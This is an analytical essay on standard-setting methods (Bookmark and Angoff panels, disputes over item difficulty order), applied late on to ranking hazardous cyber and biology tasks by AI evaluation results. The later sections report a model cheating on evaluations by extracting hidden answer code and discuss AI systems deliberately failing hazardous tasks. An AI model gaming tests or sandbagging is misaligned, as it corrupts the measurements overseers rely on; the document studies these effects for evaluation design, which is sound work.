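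The experiments give little reason to think that panelists would have arrived at the booklet's order on their own. Peabody reviews two studies, published in 2002 and 2009, in which discussion brought Angoff panelists' ratings closer to one another but not to examinees' results. Their ratings came closer to the results only after they saw the data. In two later studies, separate groups of panelists gave first ratings that matched each other better than they matched the results. The panelists shared an idea of what makes an item hard that differed from what examinees found hard.

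If panelists don't object to a booklet, therefore, most of them have probably moved toward its order after seeing it. They may have good reasons. A panelist who learns that an item is harder than she thought may look again and find a tempting wrong option she had missed, and she then agrees with the order in the full sense. But if this were the explanation, accurate data should persuade panelists more than false data. In 2009, Clauser and colleagues found substantial changes with both, and Mee and colleagues found little difference between them even when panelists had been told to expect errors. Those results suggest that panelists defer to the data they are given, at least when the errors are moderate.

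Other results show that panelists keep some of their own judgment. Most of the physicians in the accidental experiment stayed near their first ratings, and the warned panels relied less on the data. *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (Margolis, 2011) examines 18 panels for medical licensing examinations. Cut scores changed significantly on every panel after panelists saw data, but not in any systematic direction. Margolis takes this as a sign that panelists were not simply matching their ratings to the data.

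This argument is weaker than it looks, because two panels could both copy the data exactly and still move their cut scores in opposite directions if one began with ratings that were too high and the other with ratings that were too low. A better test would be whether each rating moved toward the figure for that item. *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges’ Cut Scores* (Margolis and Clauser, 2014), a later article on 18 such panels, also reports that panelists' cut scores generally moved closer together after they saw the data. Panelists would converge in this way whether they deferred to the figures or were persuaded by them.

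Deference is the better explanation when panelists don't object to small and medium-sized differences in order. They have little ability to tell a right order from a wrong one at this scale, so their acceptance shouldn't raise anyone's confidence that the order is correct. Silence about a very large difference is more informative, because most experts would probably notice it and resist. For example, someone should object if an item that belongs on page 5 appears on page 45.

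### From Angoff ratings to bookmarks

Most of the evidence about false data comes from Angoff panels, and there are reasons to expect both more and less deference on a Bookmark panel. An Angoff panelist has already committed to a rating before she sees the data. A Bookmark panelist sees the order before she has written down any opinion, and is then usually asked to explain why each item is harder than the one before. She will often find reasons, which should make her more likely to accept the order.

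On the other hand, the booklet gives a bookmark panelist less to copy. An Angoff panelist can replace her 70 with the 45 on the data sheet, and her rating will then match the results exactly. A page number shows only that one item is harder than another, so even a bookmark panelist who accepts the whole order must still judge for herself where the borderline examinee's success becomes too unlikely.

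Panelists may also react differently to an error of the same size under the two methods. An Angoff panelist who estimated 90% can see at once that something is wrong with a figure of 10%. A Bookmark panelist has to notice that an item is out of place among its neighbors. Where difficulties are tightly packed, altering an item's figure by a few percentage points could move it many pages, so she may object to a change that would be too small for an Angoff panelist to question.

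The studies also come from a narrow group of researchers and experts. Peabody notes that researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops tests for American doctors, did all the research on item-level data that he reviews. Several of the same people ran the two Bookmark experiments on booklet difficulty and response probability. Physicians may have more confidence in their own judgment than schoolteachers do, or more respect for statistics, and we can't tell which from these experiments. So the rates of deference in them are a poor guide to how a panel of teachers would behave.

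## How facilitators respond to disputed items

Facilitators can deal with disputed items before the panel meets, while it reviews the booklet, while panelists place their bookmarks, or afterwards. Experiments comparing these responses are hard to find, so most of the evidence for them is indirect.

### Screening the booklet

An analyst can remove faulty items before panelists see them. One common check compares each answer with the chance of success, P, that the Rasch model predicts for that examinee. The analyst scores the answer 1 or 0, subtracts P, squares the result and divides it by P(1 − P). The average over all examinees should be about 1. An examinee three logits above an item's difficulty has a 95% chance of success, so a wrong answer adds about 20 to the total being averaged. When many able examinees fail an item, the average rises, and the analyst looks for a wrong key, a second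 defensible answer or confusing wording.

Screening can't find an item that is in its right place but surprises teachers, because it compares examinees' responses with the model and doesn't measure what experts expect. After AQA removed four doubtful items from its science booklet, two of the seven panelist comments that Fowles printed were still complaints about the order. Removing an item from the booklet also creates a problem if the item stays on the test, because examinees must then answer a question that the panel never considered.

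Some programs also add items to fill gaps in difficulty. South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 grade 3 reading sc ready standard setting report* (2017) describes a booklet that included reading items from an earlier state test for this purpose. Smaller gaps make the cut score more precise, but they also make the order less certain. If two neighboring items are 0.4 logits apart and each difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.10, the chance that they are in the wrong order is about 0.2%. If the program adds an item halfway between them, each of the two new pairs has about an 8% chance of being in the wrong order.

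### Training and warm-up exercises

According to Lin, facilitators usually don't explain how IRT works, but they make clear that the items are ordered by difficulty. A panelist who then finds an item that seems out of order has little basis for deciding whether she or the booklet is wrong.

Ferrara and colleagues, who use item-descriptor matching, tell panelists to expect stretches where the items seem to jump between two performance levels. They explain that this can happen because, for example, an item fits neither level's description well or a panelist is undecided. In one workshop, panelists practiced on published NAEP history items before matching the real test items, and said afterwards that the practice had made the process clearer. The risk of this kind of training is that panelists may come to dismiss any anomaly as normal, and so fail to mention an item whose answer key is wrong.

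When researchers use bookmarks to interpret health questionnaires, their panels read vignettes instead of test items. Each vignette is a short description of a fictional patient, built from the answers most likely at a particular score. The researchers often begin with a warm-up exercise. Van Bruggen, de Vreeze and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding on thresholds for clinical relevance of PROMIS-upper extremity v2.0*, first showed panelists how to rank cake recipes from easy to difficult. Cook, You and colleagues (2025), in *Defining chronic pain impact levels*, used desserts they had already arranged from least to most fancy, so their panelists practiced placing bookmarks but not ordering.

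These studies report very few disputes over order, even though some of them asked panelists to rank the vignettes themselves. The table includes a third study, *Giving meaning to the scores of the Amsterdam instrumental activities* (Dubbelman, Terwee and colleagues, 2022), on daily functioning in people with memory problems.

| Study | Panelists | Who ordered the vignettes | Disputes over order |
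|---|---|---|---|
| van Bruggen and colleagues, arm injuries | 6 clinicians, 5 patients | Each panelist alone, then the group | Small differences between neighbors, easily settled |
| Dubbelman and colleagues, daily functioning | 6 caregivers, 13 clinicians | Caregivers alone, then in groups; clinicians received the order | None reported |
| Cook and colleagues, chronic pain | 10 patients, 5 physicians | The researchers | None reported |

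The panelists did disagree about other things. Dubbelman's two caregiver groups put the start of "severe problems" 10 points apart, which is one standard deviation on the scale. Cook's patients argued over whether to call the third level "moderate" or "bothersome" and settled it by a vote of five to four.

Vignettes are much easier to order than test items. Those in Van Bruggen's and Dubbelman's studies were half a standard deviation apart. If a standard deviation is about one logit, as in the earlier examples, that is 20 times the average gap on pages 8 to 16 of the South Carolina booklet. Van Bruggen and colleagues also acknowledge that some activities appeared in several vignettes, so panelists could compare the answers without thinking about the patient. The fictional patients' names also ran alphabetically in order of score, which may have helped the clinicians. The researchers randomized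 the names before the session with real patients, who still agreed easily.

The health studies show that panelists can record their own order before anyone influences them, at least with eight or nine vignettes, but they don't show that a warm-up prevents disputes. Ranking a 50-item booklet would take much longer, though a facilitator could ask panelists to rank a few small sets of items.

### Reviewing the items

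Lewis and Green propose that panelists thoroughly discuss what each item measures and what makes it harder than the one before. This can work when a panelist has missed something that a colleague points out, such as a tempting wrong option. But Lin cites no study in which discussion settled the disagreement, and some disagreements remained after discussion in Skaggs and Tessema's study.

The National Academies' *July 2004 Bookmark Standard-Setting Session with the 1992 NALS Data* describes how such a discussion runs. The Academies' research arm, the National Research Council, convened 42 panelists, mostly from adult education, to set cut scores for a national survey of adult literacy. They sat at nine tables of four or five, and each table worked on two of the survey's three areas. The table leaders, who had an afternoon of training the day before, were to guide the discussion without dominating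 it or pressing for agreement.

Panelists first answered all the questions in the order that test takers would see them, discussed the skills each one required, and took notes. They then received the ordered booklets and went through the items again, noting what made one harder than another. This sequence let them form their own views of difficulty before they saw the empirical order. The facilitators could have recorded the judged order by collecting a quick ranking at that stage, but the published account doesn't mention one.

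The discussion also had to be quick. The agenda gave each table two hours to study its booklet, which had 39 items for prose, 42 for quantitative tasks and 71 for documents such as bus schedules. That allowed about three minutes for each prose or quantitative item and about 100 seconds for each document item. A table that spent ten minutes on one disputed page would have had to hurry through several others.

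Asking "What makes this item harder than the one before?" can also mislead panelists, because the item may not be harder. On pages 8 to 16 of the South Carolina booklet, the eight steps from one item to the next average 0.025 logits. If each difficulty had a standard error of 0.10, roughly three of those eight pairs would be in the wrong order. A panel that followed the instructions would still explain eight increases in difficulty, including about three that don't exist, and would have no way to tell which ones those were.

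An invented reason for one item's difficulty can distort later judgments. A panelist who decides that page 12 is harder because of its vocabulary may look for hard vocabulary when she places her bookmark. Panelists may also use invented reasons when they revise the performance level descriptions, as they did in the literacy session. A facilitator could reduce the risk by first asking which of two items looks harder, and by accepting "we can't see a reason" as an answer.

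### Placing the bookmark

Facilitators may tell panelists to read past the first item that looks too hard and consider the items around it. The table shows how this can help by comparing stopping at the first item that looks too hard with stopping at the start of the first run of three such items. It assumes that the borderline examinee can do the first six items and none of the later ones, and that the panelist has a 10% chance of misjudging each item.

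| Rule | Stops too early | Stops at the right page | Stops too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item that looks too hard | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| First run of three that look too hard | 8% | 65% | 26% |

Requiring three hard items in a row prevents most early stops, and most of the rest are only one page early. But more panelists go too far, by two or three pages on average, because one hard item that looks easy breaks the run. A panel that uses the median would usually end up at the right page, whereas under the first rule nearly half its members stop short. The calculation assumes that errors on neighboring items are independent. If a panelist overestimates the difficulty of the items on a particular reading passage, she could easily judge three in a row to be hard when they aren't.

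It also assumes that panelists do what the facilitator tells them, and the literacy session suggests they may only partly do so. The organizers gave three tables an RP of 0.50, three an RP of 0.67 and three an RP of 0.80, with booklets ordered to match. Panelists who had to be 80% sure placed their bookmarks only about two items earlier than those who had to be 50% sure, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This adjustment was much too small, so the resulting cut scores differed by about 40 scale points, when ideally they would have been the same. Afterwards, 27 of 37 panelists correctly said which way they would have moved their bookmarks under a different RP, so most understood the idea better than they applied it.

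The organizers told all three groups in printed instructions that the items were "ordered from easiest to most difficult". They used a model in which items differ in discrimination, so the three booklets could have had three different orders. The instructions gave no advice on how to handle an item that seemed out of place.

A facilitator can also show panelists how close the items are on the scale. Lin describes a form that lists each item's scale location, and the item maps of Ferrara and colleagues list it too. In one of their illustrations, the items on pages 40 to 44 all have a location of 518. Panelists who see this can stop arguing about which of the five comes first. The literacy panelists' map gave only an item number and a short description for each item, so they couldn't tell whether neighboring items were nearly tied or far apart.

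Some panelists will misread item locations, as some of the teachers Baron and colleagues surveyed misread other data. A panelist might also put her bookmark in the widest gap between locations because it looks like a natural boundary, although the gap may only mean that the test has no items of that difficulty.

After the first discussion, panelists place their bookmarks again in private. The health panels in *Using bookmarking methods with orthopedic clinicians and patients with fractures* instead discussed their placements until they reached a consensus, which usually, but not always, matched the majority's earlier opinion. Some panelists may have changed their minds because they heard a better argument, and others may have wanted to be agreeable. The study suggests adopting the private second judgment that education panels already use. A panelist who still disagrees then doesn't have to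 say so in front of the others, but her bookmark won't show what she disagrees with.

### After the session

The simplest remedy is to write disputes down. NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) quotes the 1999 professional standards for testing, which call for a full description of how experts gave their judgments, including their training and instructions. A log of disputed items would fit that requirement and could list the page, the direction of the objection, the reason for it, and how many panelists shared the objection before discussion began.

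An evaluation form can collect the same information, but only if it includes a question about item order. At the end of the 2004 literacy session, panelists answered ten questions about matters such as the food, the hotel, the training and the table leaders, but none about the order of the items. Of those who responded, 94% were satisfied or very satisfied with their table's cut scores. As in Alaska, this doesn't show that they accepted the order.

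The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes a second session that September, with 30 panelists. Six people from the July panel returned as table leaders, and pairs of tables joined for the Round 3 discussion. The organizers added questions on whether panelists understood the test, the levels and the bookmark task, and 28 of the 30 said they were very comfortable with all three. The organizers used the same satisfaction form as in July. Panelists said aloud afterwards that the quantitative bookmarks had been harder to place, but the published account doesn't include a reason, so readers can't tell whether the item order contributed to the difficulty.

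Programs can also recalculate the cut score without the disputed items, but this has limited effect with bookmarks. In the ten-item example, three panelists stopped at item 5 because it looked too hard, and the other three stopped at item 8. If an analyst deletes item 5 afterwards, the first three bookmarks still come right after item 4, and the panel's cut score is still 0.05. Those panelists might have gone on to item 8 if item 5 had never been there, which would have given a cut score of 0.5, but the analyst can't tell that from their bookmarks. To find out, the facilitator would have to remove the page and ask them to place their bookmarks again.

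### Designs that record the disagreement

Item-descriptor matching avoids this problem because panelists write down a judgment for every item and can record a disagreement with the order by assigning an item to a lower level than its neighbors. They also ask what makes each item harder than those before it, so the method doesn't remove the pressure to invent reasons.

Ferrara and colleagues use an invented mathematics test as an illustration. The table shows the pages around the test's lowest cut score. The last column counts the items that would conflict with a cut placed right after each page, which are "Basic" items below the cut and "Below Basic" items above it.

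| Page | Location | Panelist's match | Conflicts if the cut comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 490 | Below Basic | 3 |
| 9 | 492 | Basic | 4 |
| 10 | 496 | Below Basic | 3 |
| 11 | 497 | Basic | 4 |
| 12 | 497 | Basic | 5 |
| 13 | 499 | Below Basic | 4 |
| 14 | 499 | Below Basic | 3 |
| 15 | 500 | Basic | 4 |

The threshold region begins at the first "Basic" item, on page 9, and ends just before the first run of three, which starts on page 15. Panelists can choose a place inside the region, or an analyst can take the midpoint between its first and last items, which is 495.5. A panelist who stopped at the first Basic item would have set a cut score of 490.

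Ferrara and colleagues argue that a midpoint should be less sensitive than a bookmark to small changes in item locations, and planned to test this in two state programs. The argument is plausible for small changes, since if the item on page 9 moves by 2 points without changing its place in the order, the midpoint moves by 1. But one very odd item can still shift the midpoint a good deal. If a Basic item were on page 4, at 482, the region would start there and the midpoint would fall to 490.5. A panelist who places the cut by hand can ignore such an item, and the method encourages her to treat it as an anomaly.

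The method doesn't produce agreement by itself. In a science workshop, five panelists' threshold regions together covered items 13 to 47. After discussing the items at both ends, they narrowed this to 20 to 41. Their cut scores then ranged from 190 to 200, and no panelist would change their score. The panel settled on a point between items 29 and 30 only after the workshop leaders showed them the pass rates, told them that some convergence was desirable and rephrased the question. Discussing the items had narrowed the dispute, but the request for convergence may have contributed as much to the final agreement.

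Recording item-by-item matches also makes it possible to check afterwards which items the panel as a whole considers misplaced. Engelhard's model could be used for this because the matches, unlike ratings derived from bookmarks, can fall as well as rise through the booklet.

In Embedded Standard Setting, which Lewis and Cook proposed in 2020, content experts classify each item by performance level while the test is being written. After the test is given, the analyst looks for the cut scores that conflict least with those classifications. In the example above, cuts after pages 8, 10 and 14 tie for the fewest conflicts, with three each. Weighting each conflict by its distance from the cut breaks the tie in favor of 497.

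The remaining conflicts identify the items to re-examine. Experts classify the items without seeing the order, so they don't have to accept it first. But the result depends heavily on how well they classify. If their classifications are only weakly related to difficulty, many cuts will fit about equally badly, and the best-fitting one will mean very little.

### Defending the data or checking the item

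When panelists dispute an item, the facilitator can usually defend the data. If thousands of examinees have taken the test, their results are far better evidence of difficulty than one panelist's opinion, especially when comparing items on neighboring pages. Deleting whatever items the panel dislikes would also replace the empirical order with one based on the panel's judgment.

Facilitators have the strongest reason to check an item's key when the item seems far out of place. Suppose one item in 200 still has a wrong key after screening, and a panelist would strongly object to 80% of such items and 5% of sound ones. If one panelist objects to an item, the chance that its key is wrong is only about 7%. If three object independently, the chance is about 95%. Even a single objection is worth checking, because looking up the key takes a minute and an undetected error could move the item across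 most of the booklet.

Independent objections are hard to get, though. Three people who have just discussed an item may be repeating one opinion, so the log should record objections before the discussion. Even experts who have never met can share the same mistaken idea of what makes an item hard. If the answer key and wording are sound, the analyst can re-estimate the item's difficulty for the group the panelist has in mind, and the facilitator can explain that the item is in the right place for the whole population even if it isn't for the panelist's students.

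Some panelists object to an item's place in the booklet for reasons other than its difficulty. Lin quotes Zieky's criticism that a booklet ordered by difficulty gives panelists no way to separate items by their importance, their place in the curriculum or their use on the job. On a mathematics test, problem-solving items tend to be hard and so end up at the back, where a panel may leave them out of what students must master. A panelist who complains that such an item comes too late may already know that students find it hard. In that case, more data on difficulty won't resolve her objection, and the facilitator would do better to discuss the performance level description with her.

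Removing an item that stops panelists early also tends to raise the cut score once they place their bookmarks again. In the ten-item example, it could lower the pass rate from 48% to 31%. A program should therefore decide what justifies removing an item before anyone knows how the removal would change the pass rate.

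## What an order derived from AI results measures

An analyst who orders hazardous tasks by AI results treats the AI systems as the examinees. The calculations are the same as for a school test booklet, but there are far fewer examinees, and what is hard for them differs from what is hard for people.

### Building the order

The analyst has the systems attempt the tasks and records the results in a table like the one for a school test, with systems instead of students in the rows. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a row can stand for a model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps, so the same model with another scaffold gets its own row. The analyst then fits an IRT model, calculates each task's location and sorts the tasks by it. Ability now means the ability of AI systems, so the borderline examinee would be a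 system that only just reaches the danger level.

If every system attempts every task once, the Rasch model orders tasks by how many systems solved them. When some results are missing, this count can mislead, because a task that only strong systems tried will look too easy. The IRT model corrects for this. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had results for 51% of the possible system-task pairs. When they deleted 70% of those results at random, the re-estimated difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

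Tasks that no system solves are a worse problem, because the results fit any sufficiently high difficulty. On a list of hazardous tasks, these could be the ones that matter most. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out when they analyzed Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), 32 models attempted 500 problems in each of three areas, and every model failed every time on 43 programming problems and 30 mathematics problems. In a booklet of the programming problems, the 43 unsolved ones would be together at the back in no meaningful order.

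Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used the Rasch model to calibrate test items on nine AI models, with 40 attempts per model on each item. They kept an item only if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. This rule makes sense for comparing current models, but on a list of hazardous tasks it would remove every task that none of them can do yet.

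A model that lets discrimination vary requires estimating a second number for each task, and a small set of systems may not provide enough data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the difficulty estimate becomes unstable when discrimination is close to zero.

### Three orders of difficulty

An order derived from AI results measures only how difficult the tasks are for AI systems, but an expert who reads a booklet in that order may be thinking about how hard they are for people. Difficulty for people can be judged by experts or measured from people's results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, relies on expert judgment when it grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from under a year to ten years or more. Problem ratings on the programming contest site Codeforces are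 based on contestants' results.

An expert can therefore disagree with the booklet's order because she has misjudged what people find hard, as teachers often do on school tests. She can also disagree when she is right about people, because different tasks are hard for AI systems.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, the AI-derived difficulties of the 500 programming problems correlated at only 0.52 with their Codeforces ratings. The two orders disagree on about a third of pairs, by the formula for reversed pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably measurement error, and the 43 unsolved problems have no exact AI difficulty, so the true figure may be smaller.

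An expert's order can differ from an AI-derived one because she misjudges what is hard for people and because different items are hard for AI systems. Suppose her judgments correlate 0.7 with measured difficulty for people and are otherwise unrelated to difficulty for AI systems. They would correlate 0.36 (0.7 × 0.52) with the AI-derived order, and she would reverse 38% of its pairs, compared with 25% of the pairs in an order based on people's results. An expert who works with AI systems every day might do better by directly judging difficulty for those systems.

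### The precision that 20 systems allow

Each attempt at a task adds P(1 − P) units of information about its Rasch difficulty, where P is the chance of success. An attempt adds the most, 0.25 units, when P is 50%, so twenty systems provide at most 5 units. The standard error of the difficulty is then at least 1/√5, or about 0.45 logits, and the standard error of the difference between two tasks is at least 0.63. If the tasks are really 0.5 logits apart, there is at least a 21% chance that the results will reverse them. Two tasks often tie with so few systems, and this figure counts half the ties as reversals. Real systems differ in ability, so many will have a chance of success well above or below 50% on any given task, which makes the error larger.

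The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of systems, with one attempt each.

| Systems | Standard error at best | Chance of reversal, tasks 0.5 logits apart | Chance of reversal, tasks 1 logit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | 33% | 19% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 30% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 21% | 6% |
| 32 | 0.35 | 16% | 2% |
| 87 | 0.21 | 5% | under 0.1% |

School data are far more precise. The items in *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) have a median of 2,155 student answers each and a median standard error of 0.054 logits. At that precision, two items 0.5 logits apart would almost never swap order. With twenty systems, a task can also have only 21 possible success counts, so a Rasch booklet of 50 tasks would contain many ties.

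Running each system several times is easier than finding more systems, but it adds less information than the number of attempts suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The expected figure is about 60% under a statistical model that treats attempts as independent and predicts success only from how long the task takes people. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which explains part of the gap. But a system can also have a weakness specific to one task, and more attempts at that task only measure the weakness more precisely.

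If a system's attempts at the same task correlate at 0.5, 40 attempts provide about as much information as two independent ones. The nine models that Wang and colleagues used would then provide about as much information per item as 18 independent attempts, instead of 360. Systems from the same developer may also share weaknesses, which would reduce the information further.

### Tasks on which stronger systems do worse

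Under the Rasch model, a stronger system has a better chance of success on every task. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether this holds. They used three sets of six models, ordered the models in each set by overall benchmark score, and collected 20 answers from each model to every question. For each question, they found the best-fitting sequence of success rates that never falls as the models get stronger. They flagged the question if the observed rates departed from that sequence by more than chance would usually explain, using a 5% threshold.

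| Benchmark | Flagged, Qwen3 models | Flagged, Qwen2.5 models | Flagged, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 9% | 4% | 28% |

A flagged question may not have a single location. If four models, from weakest to strongest, succeed 30%, 70%, 50% and 80% of the time, the success rate rises past two-thirds twice.

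Some of the flagged questions were faulty. Hu and colleagues found duplicate options, wrong reference answers and an error in their own processing of MATH. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) describes a way to look for such faults by checking whether success on one item rises with success on the others. But a sound question can be flagged because a weaker model happens to be good at that kind of problem.

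The flagged share of GSM8K rises from 4% with one family of models to 28% with the mixed set, so the choice of systems matters. Results from one family may fit a single order more closely because the models differ mainly in size. A list of hazardous tasks would probably use systems from several developers, so the mixed set is the better guide. The GPQA figures are less certain to apply to such a list, because the Qwen models were fairly small and the weaker ones may often have been guessing.

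### Human time as a rival order

Tasks can also be ordered by how long they take people. METR, a research nonprofit, uses this order to measure AI progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected human completion times, ranging from one second to 30 hours, for about 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the AI systems' average success rates.

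This agreement is much closer than for the Codeforces problems, but the longest tasks take about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Such a wide range raises a correlation without making similar tasks any easier to order, as Benton's example of single-digit sums shows. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, one that took ten times as long was barely harder for AI systems.

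Many of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so ordering these tasks by human time mostly means ordering them by expert judgment. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Only five tasks are designed to take at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports measured times for just over a third of the tasks in AISI's separate cyber suite, with few for the six longest.

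Measured times also depend on who does the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the people METR times know less about the context. On a set of METR's software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Because this factor varies, the order of tasks can change with who is timed. For example, two tasks that take a maintainer 10 and 20 minutes could take a contractor 180 and 100.

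A short time doesn't always mean that a task is easy for people, either, because METR averages only the successful attempts. A task that most people fail but the rest finish quickly will therefore look easy. On the two suites with longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR (2026) says it left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

The relation between human time and AI success also varies by field. METR found that the length of task AI systems can handle is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A system that succeeds at two-hour software tasks half the time would do equally well on visual tasks of one to three minutes. If a booklet mixed the two kinds, a ten-minute visual task would come before a one-hour programming task when ordered by human time, but probably after it when ordered by AI results.

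AI-derived difficulty may track human time less closely on cyber tasks than on software tasks in general. Liu and colleagues compared the two on METR's tasks and got an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.81. On Cybench, where they compared predicted times with the fastest human solutions, it was 0.45. Biology could complicate the comparison further, since laboratory work often includes waiting, which adds hours without making a task harder.

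### Where systems stop in a simulated network attack

If human time were a good guide to AI difficulty, AI systems would fail mostly at the steps that take people longest. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network could help test this. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

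These results broadly agree with human time. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six separate cyber tasks of eight hours or more, but not on the 20-hour attack. But AISI's two posts don't give a human time for each step, so we can't tell from them whether the attempts ended at the steps that take people longest.

The averages weakly suggest that the hardest steps come later. If the steps must be done in order and Mythos Preview had the same chance on each, finishing 3 times in 10 would imply about a 96% chance of completing each step, and failed attempts would end after about 12 steps on average. The seven real failures got through about 18, but with so few failures the difference could easily be chance.

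The chain also makes it hard to rank the steps by difficulty. A system that gets stuck on step 18 never tries step 19, so counting step 19 as a failure may make that step look harder than it is. Even if every step had the same 96% chance of success, 93% of attempts would complete step 2 and only 32% would complete step 30. To measure each step fairly, AISI would have to start systems at that step with the earlier work done.

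The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so an expert who expected it to get stuck on the industrial equipment would have been wrong. The later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Refusals, tools and cheating

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* notes that a difficulty estimate can also reflect other factors, such as strict scoring or the systems' familiarity with a task. Familiarity is a particular concern with public hacking challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its tests, points out that competitors publish their solutions online. A model that has seen a solution may solve the task easily, while the human completion time recorded in the original competition stays the same.

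Counting refusals as failures makes a task look harder than it is. Suppose 20 equally able systems have a 70% chance of success on task A and 50% on task B, so that A is 0.85 logits easier. If 8 of the systems refuse A, the success rate on A falls to 42%, and A looks 0.32 logits harder than B. Developers train models to refuse requests that seem dangerous, so refusals could push the most dangerous-looking tasks to the back of the booklet even if the systems could do them easily. Evaluators can reduce this problem if the developer gives them a model without the usual safeguards. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards.

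Tools and budgets can also change the order. AISI usually limits a model to processing 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest cyber tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time, so that task no longer ranked as harder than the other five.

A change that helps equally on every task doesn't affect a Rasch order, because it only raises the systems' estimated ability. When METR switched evaluation software, two of the five models it compared did significantly better with the old version, but only three tasks showed a significant difference. This is some evidence that the switch didn't change the order much, although five models are too few to reveal small changes in individual tasks.

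Cheating had a much larger effect in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's main measure, the length of task a model completes half the time, was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

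The order of the tasks also depends on how cheating is counted. Counting it as success makes tasks that are poorly protected against cheating look easy, while counting it as failure makes them look hard, even though the model might have solved them honestly. When METR discarded the cheating attempts instead, it had no data on several informative long tasks.

A system could also fail on purpose. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment but reported no deliberate failures in its summary. The Rasch order would stay the same if a system held back equally on every task, but if it held back only on hazardous tasks, those tasks would move toward the back of the booklet. Refusals have the same effect, but deliberate failures would look like ordinary ones to the analyst.

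### How a new generation may reorder the tasks

A new generation of models changes the Rasch order only if it improves more on some tasks than on others, and there are signs that this has happened. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later model. Tasks that require recovery from mistakes therefore probably became easier relative to others. AISI also finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token limits, which may have made long tasks relatively easier for them.

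The stability that Liu and colleagues found doesn't rule this out, because deleting results at random leaves both old and new systems in the data. A better test would estimate task difficulties separately for older and newer systems and compare the two orders. But with ten systems in each group, the difference between a task's two estimates would have a standard error of at least 0.89 logits. A task's estimated difficulty would have to change by about 1.8 logits for anyone to be confident that the change was real.

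Evaluators may not be able to collect more data on the older systems. When METR updated its suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The newest systems can be uninformative because they solve the tasks too reliably. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest cyber tasks every time, so its results don't show which of them is hardest.

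## Whether biosecurity and cyber experts would accept the order

No study seems to have asked biosecurity or cyber experts to review an AI-derived order of hazardous tasks, or to place a bookmark in one. Any answer is therefore an inference from related research, mainly forecasts of AI results and workshops in which security experts judged tasks that someone else had put in order.

Accepting the order could mean believing that the tasks get harder for AI systems from front to back, placing a threshold in the order despite any doubts about it, or being willing to defend that threshold as the point where a system becomes dangerous. People can do one of these without the others. In Alaska, at least 17% of panelists said they would defend cut scores from an order they hadn't endorsed. An expert could also believe the whole order but reject the threshold because she thinks success on such tasks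 is a poor guide to real attacks.

### Cyber experts and an order they partly disputed

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe the closest thing to a Bookmark panel on hazardous tasks. In a two-hour online workshop, they showed cybersecurity experts five hacking challenges from Cybench, ordered by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. This order is based on human performance, but the paper notes that AI models also rarely solve a challenge with a long solve time while failing those with shorter times.

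For each challenge, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that challenge and nothing harder. They estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in creating malware. Without a model, the chance was 25%. They had 15 minutes per challenge to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise. These are the final estimates of the five experts with estimates for every challenge. Experts 1, 3 and 4 were in one discussion group, and experts 5 and 7 in the other.

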